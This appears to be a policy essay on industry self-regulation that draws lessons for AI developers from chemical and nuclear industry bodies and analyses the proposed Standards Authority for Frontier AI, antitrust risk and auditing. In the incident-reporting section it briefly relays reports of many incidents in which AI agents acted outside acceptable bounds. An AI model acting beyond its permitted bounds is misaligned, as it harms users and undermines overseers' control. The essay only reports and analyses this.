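Members' reports to the association listed the practices they claimed to have adopted, but the public couldn't use them to check whether a particular plant was polluting less. The register gave the pounds of each chemical released by each plant, for members and non-members alike, with data going back to before the programme began. Outsiders could therefore check whether members had started out polluting more than non-members and whether they improved after joining.

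Companies also supplied the figures in the register, but it was valuable because the law required members and non-members alike to report, the list of chemicals was fixed and the public could see the data. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each firm. In nuclear power, insurers and a government regulator put this kind of pressure on operators.

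Their research may have contributed to changes in the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role. A defender of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

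### Certification after 2005

The American Chemistry Council made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Accredited auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and firms had to renew their certificates every three years. This gave Responsible Care the third-party assessment it had lacked, but it doesn't seem to have reduced pollution. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other firms across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

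The results for accidents were similar. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both studies accounted for firms choosing to join. Neither proves that certification did nothing, since members might, for example, have made improvements before the first audits, which would make its effect look smaller.

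These results may reflect what the auditors checked. They certified that a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. The association's earlier, optional verification had the same limit. In Nash's example, the verifiers would confirm that a firm had a plan for chemical transport accidents but not judge whether it would work.

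An AI consortium could make the same mistake if its auditors certified that developers have frontier AI frameworks and follow them, but didn't check the test results.

### From chemical plants to AI models

AI developers have the clear advantage of being few in number. Suppose a contribution is worth 20 to an industry. Split among five firms, that is 4 each, but split among the chemical industry's 1,500 firms, it is about 0.01 each. Members of a small group can also more easily notice who isn't contributing. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects that a compulsory body for the leading developers would have perhaps a dozen members.

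It is less clear that AI developers share a reputation. Nash observes that environmental codes tend to appear in industries that sell to other manufacturers, where the public knows the risks but rarely sees the benefits. The pharmaceutical industry, whose customers feel the benefits, had no plans for such a code. AI companies sell branded products directly to the public, so in this respect they are more like drug makers than chemical makers. When the US government ordered Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it left OpenAI's online. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal might still damage every developer. Short of that, AI developers have less reason than chemical makers to protect the industry's reputation rather than their own.

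Honest assessment also costs the most for the firm with the most dangerous model, because a bad result could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. If honesty costs that firm 30 instead of 10, it gains 26 by stopping, so a penalty of 7 would keep its four rivals honest but not that firm. A consortium that charges every member the same penalty could therefore get good assessments of the safer models but not of the most dangerous one, where assessment matters most.

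Open-weight developers outside the group create a problem that the chemical industry didn't have. An attacker who can download a model and remove its safeguards doesn't have to defeat any other firm's, whereas a dirty chemical plant doesn't undo the work of a clean one elsewhere. If this cut the value of each contribution from 4 to 2, five contributors would net 0 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, and each would gain 8 by stopping while the others continued.

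AI also has no public equivalent of the emissions register, in which every developer would have to report the same measurement for every model. Building one would be harder than it was for chemicals, because plants release pollution every day, while the most severe AI harms are rare. Similarly, King and Lenox set aside chemical accidents because rare events provide little information about any one firm. A register for AI would therefore have to record test results, which are only indirect evidence of harm. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest, but it covered only four developers' safeguards, at one point in time.

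### Evidence from AI developers

The public record shows AI developers doing things that look like each form of free-riding. It doesn't show why they did them.

| Form | What is documented | What remains an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underpaying | Nvidia's staff helped write the AILuminate benchmark, but the company kept one of its own models out of the results | That Nvidia wanted to avoid a poor grade |
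| Staying outside | xAI was not in the Frontier Model Forum, and its model was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test | That xAI benefits from the Forum's work, or that joining would have made its model safer |
| Joining for the badge | Google co-founded the Forum, but its model also did badly in FAR.AI's test | That Google joined for the reputation and neglected the work |

The evidence against Google is the weakest. Google helped pay for the Forum's research fund, and its models later had the two best results on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. A company that had joined only for appearances would probably not have done either. The case against Nvidia is stronger, because its conduct comes close to free-riding whatever its motive.

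King and Lenox compared members of the chemical programme with many similar firms before and after the members joined. Nobody has done this for AI, where there may never be enough firms for such a study because there are six members and few comparable outsiders. Researchers could instead run a fixed set of tests on each developer's models over time and see whether the results change after the developer joins.

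There is better evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments. Thomas quotes Anthropic as saying it dropped its pledge because unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also says the same pressure led OpenAI to spend less time on safety testing before releases, but this is his interpretation in an opinion piece arguing for compulsory regulation, and he gives no figures. Anthropic's explanation comes from the company itself and is consistent with the competitor clauses in several firms' frameworks.

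A developer that cuts back because its rivals do too little has the same effect on the firms that continue as a free-rider in the usual sense, though it isn't taking advantage of their work. In the five-firm example, each firm that continues loses 4 whenever another stops, whatever the reason.

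## Nuclear power: peer inspections that grade every plant

American nuclear utilities fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects all their plants against the same written standards and grades each plant from 1 to 5. They founded it in 1979, several years before the chemical industry launched Responsible Care. Each programme followed an accident at one company that hurt all the others in its industry, but INPO sent inspectors, while Responsible Care at first relied on members' reports about themselves.

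### Why one accident threatened every operator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the accident turned the public and regulators against nuclear power in general, which reduced profits and slowed expansion across the industry. The utilities were "hostages of each other", as Joseph Rees put it in the title of his 1996 book on nuclear safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damning evidence about both companies began to come out, and other utilities pressed for a settlement.

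Utilities also share the cost of an accident. Reddy explains in a blog post on AI insurance that under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator owes an extra premium after a major accident at any operator's plant. If $5 billion were split equally across 100 reactors, a company with ten reactors would owe $500 million for an accident at another company's plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a chapter that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote about itself. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. INPO's budget of about $110 million comes to $5 million per member, while the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue came to half a million dollars. INPO bases its fees on how many sites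 and reactors a member has, so a large operator can't easily underpay. About a third of INPO's technical employees are on loan from utilities, typically for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

### From standards to a grade

INPO evaluates plants against "performance objectives and criteria" that it writes with its members. These cover 15 areas, including operations, maintenance, radiation protection and leadership, and often exceed federal requirements. INPO publishes them jointly with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), so inspectors in other countries use the same criteria.

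Each plant is evaluated about every two years. Full WANO peer reviews, with teams of roughly 18 to 25 experts, alternate with smaller INPO site visits. The teams include staff from other utilities. They watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and, where the timing allows, observe refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They also look at how managers make decisions and whether staff learn from the plant's mistakes.

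The team then lists the plant's weaknesses and meets the utility's chief executive to explain the results, including the overall grade. It often includes concerns it can't yet prove, so the utility can deal with them before performance suffers. INPO expects the utility to fix the weaknesses and checks whether it has. Between visits, INPO follows operating data from every plant and gives more attention to any that seem to be getting worse. It can require the weakest plants to follow a recovery plan.

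INPO's grades date from a 1983 meeting of chief executives, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They run from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose margin of safety is substantially reduced. As of 2007, INPO hadn't given a 5 in more than a decade. The Oil & Gas Journal reports that all the plants receive grades at an INPO conference of chief executives, so an executive with a poorly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

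INPO therefore acts as a shared judge, which AI developers' own assessments lack. Its inspectors also see the same kind of work at many plants, which should reduce the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings.

The grades are only partly comparable because they depend on inspectors' judgement, and there seems to be no public study of whether two teams would give the same plant the same grade. Since 2021, the size of the smaller visits has depended on the plant's performance, starting from a core team of four. This saves effort, but strong plants get a less thorough examination than weak ones, so a hidden fault at a strong plant might go unnoticed for longer.

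Grades from different years are even harder to compare. INPO said in 2007 that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant while its standards rose substantially. A plant graded 2 in 2007 might therefore have been better run than one graded 1 in the 1980s. Similarly, an AILuminate grade can change when the reference system improves.

The grade measures how well a company runs its plant, which is only one factor in the plant's risk. Two plants graded 2 could pose different risks if one had an older reactor design or stood closer to a city.

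### What gives the grades force

If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive. INPO can then go to the company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership, which it had never needed to do as of 2007. The chemical industry's association never expelled a member either, but a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and carry on much as before.

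A nuclear operator would have trouble leaving INPO. Trout notes that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, insures only INPO members. INPO says that losing membership would make it harder for a utility to get insurance and significantly affect its continued operation. Members also have a financial reason to care about their grades, because NEIL reads INPO's reports and the results affect premiums.

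Insurance alone did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose owner already had liability cover from a different group, American Nuclear Insurers. Trout suggests that a mutual is better at preventing accidents than an ordinary insurer. That is plausible, since the owners of a mutual pay for one another's losses, but a single accident is weak evidence, and Trout works for a company that insures AI.

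The NRC can revoke an operator's licence. INPO normally lets utilities report their own violations of federal rules, but if a utility doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. Trout cites a case from Rees's book in which INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damning information to the NRC. Peer pressure apparently hadn't been enough. Trout also cites Rees and Neil Gunningham's argument that utilities keep policing themselves partly because they fear stricter regulation if they stop.

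As in the five-firm example, detection and penalties both matter here, and INPO increases the chance of the first and the size of the second. Membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that left would risk losing its insurance and attract the regulator's attention. INPO describes compliance with some of its recommendations as "mandatory". In practice it works more like a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and can enforce them, usually under a government regulator.

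The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. As quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission wrote that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its "lowest-performing members". It also noted that both industries need government permission to operate. Its co-chairman said it might recommend a similar body for oil, but Claims Journal (2010) reported that any such body would add to strong federal regulation rather than replace it.

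### Private grades and public ratings

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations argues that plant staff speak frankly to its inspectors because they trust the inspectors to keep what they say private. It forbids members to share its reports with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and expects members to keep the reports out of lawsuits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes separate ratings.

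| Reader | What the reader can see |
| --- | --- |
| The plant's owner | The full INPO report and the grade |
| Other utilities' chief executives | Grades, but not the detailed findings |
| NEIL, the insurer | INPO's evaluation reports and other data |
| The NRC | Results that a plant chooses to show it, and some evaluations in progress if the member agrees |
| The public | The NRC's own ratings |

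The NRC publicly rates reactors on five levels of performance, using its inspections and measurements such as unplanned shutdowns. In its 2012 letters to plant owners, it found that 99 of 104 reactors were performing at a high level (NRC, 2012). A resident can use these ratings to find out whether a local reactor is among the few with serious problems, but they are less useful for ranking the other 99. They mainly show whether a plant meets federal requirements, while INPO looks for excellence beyond those requirements.

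Documents that reach a government agency can also become public. The NRC released INPO's 1982 evaluation of the Browns Ferry plant after a freedom-of-information request, according to an NRC index (2020). This may be one reason INPO, in its 2007 report, encouraged plants to let NRC staff read their results on site.

The secrecy has a drawback even for safety, because outside researchers can't check whether plants with poor grades go on to have more accidents, so they can't tell whether INPO is grading the right things. INPO could give researchers old grades without the inspectors' detailed notes, and this probably wouldn't discourage frank conversations much today.

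Keeping grades confidential would do more harm in AI than in nuclear power, where most people don't choose their electricity by plant. A hospital choosing between AI models would get no help from a confidential grade, though an insurer or regulator with access to the grades could still use them.

### The record, and who deserves credit

According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

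These figures come from INPO, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its regulation after Three Mile Island, and utilities had their own reasons to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Closing weak plants would have raised the averages too.

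These causes are harder to separate because the grades are private. A researcher with access to the grades could test whether plants that received a poor one later improved more than similar plants that narrowly avoided one. Looking only at plants with poor grades would be misleading, because plants often do better after an unusually bad year anyway.

In the worst known failure under this system, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found in 2002 that leaking boric acid had corroded deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO had been evaluating plants for about two decades, and the NRC had also been inspecting them, but neither had stopped the damage in time. INPO blamed the plant's weak safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry.

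INPO then told every American plant to teach managers about the Davis-Besse case, assess its own attitude to safety and investigate any abnormal reading that staff couldn't explain. INPO's inspectors reviewed what each plant had done, and in 2003 INPO began special visits to look for similar leaks and corrosion. The case shows that peer inspection can miss a serious fault, but also that a strong consortium can make every member respond to one company's failure.

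Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO and the utilities traced many of them to a few systems, such as those that supply water to the reactor, and began corrective work. INPO also admits it is struggling to reach its goal of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level.

### What AI developers could copy

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. They argue that consortia have been key to improving safety in both industries, and that voluntary initiatives can use AI firms' expertise without burdening them too much. They make five recommendations to consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. Any plan based on INPO should include regulators, since much of INPO's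 influence depends on the NRC.

A 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic AI safety are generally optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. INPO's inspection methods look adaptable, but the conditions that made utilities accept them are much harder to reproduce.

Competition is the most obvious difference. American utilities compete in some places, but the owner of a plant in Georgia usually gains little when a plant in Ohio has trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers. If OpenAI's staff inspected Anthropic's testing, they might learn how to improve their own models, and they would have a commercial reason to grade harshly. INPO can keep electricity-market data out of its exchanges and lose little safety information. Commercial and safety information are harder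 to separate in AI, because a technique for eliciting a dangerous ability may also make a model better at ordinary work. A consortium could hire permanent inspectors with no ties to its members, though these inspectors would have less recent experience of building models.

AI products also change much faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspection every two years can follow its progress, but Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months. A consortium could instead grade how well each developer tests its models and protects them from theft, and run a common set of tests on every release. These practices should change more slowly than the models. Buyers could use the grade to judge how far to trust a developer's own assessment, and the test results to help compare models.

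Peer inspection could help even if every developer were honest. Trout points out that as more well-meaning developers act independently, it becomes more likely that one of them will make a catastrophic mistake. If six developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%. If a second, independent team with the same error rate had to agree with each judgment, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. Inspectors from the same industry would share some blind spots, so the real benefit would be smaller.

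INPO's system for learning from accidents may be the easiest part of its work to copy. The Frontier Model Forum has looked to nuclear energy and aviation for lessons on sharing safety information. INPO's members report the most urgent events within six working days. INPO then decides which lessons apply to everyone, requires members to act on the most important ones and checks that they have. The Forum places no such duty on its members.

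Financial pressure would be harder to create. According to Trout, the insurance now available to AI companies covers small and medium-sized accidents involving their products, but not catastrophes. He proposes a law requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through a mutual insurer, which he doubts they would set up unprompted. Such an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that rejected inspections, as NEIL can with a nuclear operator. Without such an insurer, a developer that received a poor grade could resign from the consortium and keep selling its models.

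## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It might set common standards for testing, which the Frontier Model Forum hasn't done. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

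The Authority is probably still a plan. One news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in October, but no major news outlet seems to have reported a launch by early December. Most of what the public knows about the Authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, but OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

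### How the plan lost its government supervisor

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would test the most powerful models before release. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the tests uncovered a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

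Hassabis also wanted to require frontier models to pass the body's assessment, though ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why companies outside the United States would submit to American approval. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that rivals praised the proposal, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The Trump administration was divided on the proposal.

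The companies first sought a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, says the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

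The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

### What FINRA has and the Authority lacks

Hassabis and the three companies modelled the proposed authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. FINRA sends examiners into those firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

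| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers, by law | Volunteers at first, with a required assessment in view | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; rules for other members undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | US-backed | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A model could fail its assessment | Not set out |
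| Who does the checking | FINRA's own examiners | The body itself | Undecided |

Brokers also use a common method to calculate their capital. Each must hold enough to pay its customers if it fails, and an SEC rule specifies the calculation. For example, a broker that owns $1 million of ordinary listed shares generally has to deduct 15% in case their price falls, so it counts them as $850,000. Two brokers with the same shares get the same figure, and FINRA checks that they have followed the rule.

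A broker that thinks its shares are safer than average can't choose a smaller deduction, although a few of the largest firms may use their own models with the SEC's permission. The standard deduction will be wrong for some brokers, so the rule gives up some accuracy for comparability. AI developers have no similar formula, so the Authority would have to write one before its examiners had anything to check.

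Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. If a member released a model that the Authority's tests had shown to be dangerous, expulsion would mean little as long as the member could keep selling its models. By contrast, a nuclear operator that INPO suspended might lose its insurance. The Authority could publish the test result, and the developer might lose customers as a result. Members would have to agree to publication before any of them knew whose model would do badly.

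### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the planned Authority would support third-party testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments and set qualifications for auditors.

The work on commitments might bring the quickest gains in comparability. A developer that promises outside testing before release could give the testers four days, as OpenAI once gave SecureBio, or several weeks. The Authority could set a minimum testing period, fix the amount of elicitation, and specify whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The three companies could adopt these rules without new science if they were willing to accept the same ones.

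Incident reports are harder to compare because, as with jailbreaks, the number found depends on how hard people look. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 such incidents a year, but the first monitors its agents closely and catches 80% of the incidents, while the second catches 20%. They would report 800 and 200, so the more careful firm would look four times as dangerous.

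To make incident counts comparable, the Authority would need to estimate what share of incidents each firm detects, as well as set a common definition of "incident". An auditor could perhaps stage fake incidents and count how many each firm notices. A firm that reported 800 incidents with an 80% detection rate and a firm that reported 200 with a 20% detection rate would both have an estimated total of 1,000.

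The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself, and this choice matters more for comparability than any other. If the Authority only wrote standards and approved auditors, two members' scores might differ because different auditors tested their models. Testing by the Authority would give all members the same assessor as well as the same procedure.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt the center has the resources to keep up and want to add to its tests. The center's role might overlap with the proposed authority's, and the group hasn't settled how to divide the work.

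An Authority that tested models would face questions about its own independence, since it would depend on the companies for money and access. The names under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Center. Both are well qualified, but Google might reasonably object if someone with a seat on that board helped to grade its models against OpenAI's. (The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list, so neither may end up involved.)

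A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, which could have set common tests. They may want a second body because the Forum also includes Meta, whose chief executive opposes the idea, though none of the three has publicly given this as a reason.

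### Meta, Cohere and the open-weight developers

Meta holds that each company should take responsibility for making its own products safe. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to Fladgate, he also argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

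He is partly right, because a company knows its own models better than any outsider does and will lose customers if its chatbot harms them. But the incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers attack using the company's model. Responsible Care's results for accidents and emissions fit this pattern. Meta's approach also leaves each company to judge itself by its own method.

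李 reports that the planners don't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-weight developers, though later rounds could if their models became capable enough. The Authority would choose the benchmarks used to determine which models need evaluation. If developers ran these benchmarks themselves, one that wanted to avoid evaluation could make little effort to bring out its model's abilities and report a score below the threshold, so someone else should run them.

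Leaving out open-weight models would create a gap, because testing before release is most valuable for them. A company can withdraw a faulty model that it hosts, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Many developers of open-weight models are Chinese, and they seem to have little reason to join a body that three American rivals control.

Some smaller developers think the Authority's founders want to hold them back. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interests in that dispute. SaferAI's researchers gave its safety framework the lowest score of the twelve they examined, so a strict common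 standard would probably require more changes from Cohere than from its larger rivals.

Gomez's charge is most convincing on fixed costs. Suppose a common assessment costs $2 million per model. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on each assessment, while a company with $50 million would spend 4%. The Authority could reduce this burden by setting fees in proportion to revenue and exempting models that are far from any dangerous threshold.

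A waiting period would have the opposite effect if it applied only to the leading companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A 30-day wait before each release would use up nearly a quarter of that lead. Leading companies would therefore have a commercial reason to want the same wait for everyone, even if they also believed it was safer. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

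### When cooperation becomes collusion

American antitrust law generally allows rivals to write technical standards together. Courts weigh the benefits of a standard against any harm to competition, but they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason.

Companies can still break the law by using a standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). An AI standards body could invite a similar lawsuit if developers of closed models voted for a safety rule that no open-weight model could meet and that had little to do with safety.

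A safety motive doesn't excuse an agreement to stop competing. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. The ruling is a problem for Hassabis's suggestion that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown. If rival developers agree to release their models later, a court may well treat that as an agreement to limit output.

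A government supervisor can provide antitrust protection as well as enforcement. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. In 1963 the Court had ruled against the exchange for cutting an outside broker's direct telephone lines to its members without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision to cut the lines. When the AI companies' plan lost its federal supervisor, it probably lost this protection too.

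The table gives a rough idea of how risky different kinds of cooperation would be.

| What rival developers do together | Likely antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a test procedure that anyone can use | Low |
| Warn each other about jailbreaks and attempted thefts | Low; in 2014 federal officials said well-designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem |
| Publish test results for released models | Fairly low, since buyers benefit too |
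| Set a minimum level of safeguards | Depends on who votes and whether outsiders can realistically meet it |
| Show each other test results and launch dates for unreleased models | High, unless an independent tester keeps them from rivals |
| Agree to delay releases | Highest |

A consortium can do most of what comparable risk assessments require without the riskiest kinds of cooperation. Its members must agree on a procedure and let someone publish the results. If an independent tester examines their unreleased models, members don't need to show them to each other. Each member can also decide alone how to respond to a bad score.

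Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Fladgate reports that he warned this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

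There may also be a bill in Congress. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that in July Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. If that is right, the bill would protect exchanges that are already fairly safe and do little for companies that want to agree on minimum safeguards or a slowdown.

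Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept planning without an antitrust waiver, so they presumably think ordinary standard-setting is already legal, and they are probably right. But a competitor that wins an antitrust case can generally collect three times its losses, so a lawyer at one of these companies might advise against any standard strict enough to exclude another company. A waiver could therefore lead to more demanding standards, though it could also protect a standard that should be challenged in court.

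### What an auditor would add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe two jobs for an auditor: verifying what a developer says about its safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to information that the developer can't make public.

Verification would make it harder for a developer to join a consortium for the reputational benefit and then not do the work its standards require. In the earlier example of five firms, raising the chance of detection from one in five to four in five would reduce the penalty needed to deter this from 30 to 7.5. That would help a body like the Authority, which may have only mild penalties.

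Verification doesn't make two developers' methods match, though. Evaluation against a standard helps with comparison only if both developers are held to the same standard and it is specific enough for two auditors to apply it the same way. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a project called Appia that aims to turn international standards into open specifications that third parties can check. The Authority could adopt such specifications instead of writing its own.

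Auditors can also differ in how thoroughly they check. Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. If the Authority required auditors to state the level in every report, buyers could see how thorough each audit was.

Developers may look for the most lenient auditor. Suppose a model's safeguards are borderline, and each of five approved auditors has an independent 30% chance of passing them. A developer that has to accept the first auditor's verdict gets a pass 30% of the time. One that can quietly try all five, and publish only a favourable report, gets at least one pass with probability

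$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

In practice auditors would often agree, so the advantage would be smaller. Requiring auditors to be qualified wouldn't remove it, because all five might be competent. The Authority could assign auditors to developers, or require developers to publish every audit they commission.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) raises a related question about the White House's agreement with AI companies: who audits the auditors? Desai runs the assessment firm Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The question still needs an answer, and the Authority's planned work on qualifications is one of the few proposals that would provide one.

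### The White House accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The agreement is only 308 words long, and weeks later the administration had still not explained how companies should carry it out, according to Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

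On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

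The accord covers Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which aren't among the Authority's planners. But nothing announced so far requires the six auditors to use the same tests, or the six sets of "internal standards" to match. Meta can sign such an agreement and still hold that each company should answer for its own products. The companies are also due to hire auditors before the Authority has set auditors' qualifications.

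The accord could still make comparison easier later. A company that has already given an auditor access to its staff and systems can add a common test with less disruption. If two signatories chose the same auditor, it could run the same test on both companies' models, though its contracts might prevent it from publishing a comparison.

### Laws that require outside checks

Governments can make outside checks compulsory, which neither the Authority nor the accord can do. Tam summarises the American rules in *United States*. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would add independent audits and evaluations before release, but none has become law.

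| Rule | Outside check | Common test method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | An auditor for each company | None announced |
| California | No general audit requirement | None; each developer publishes its own framework |
| Illinois | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | None reported |
| Australia's proposal | Independent evaluation of models | None yet |

A compliance audit normally checks whether a company has followed the rules. If those rules include the company's own framework, the audits could reward vague promises, as California's fines might. Illinois could avoid this by listing a few tests that every audit must include.

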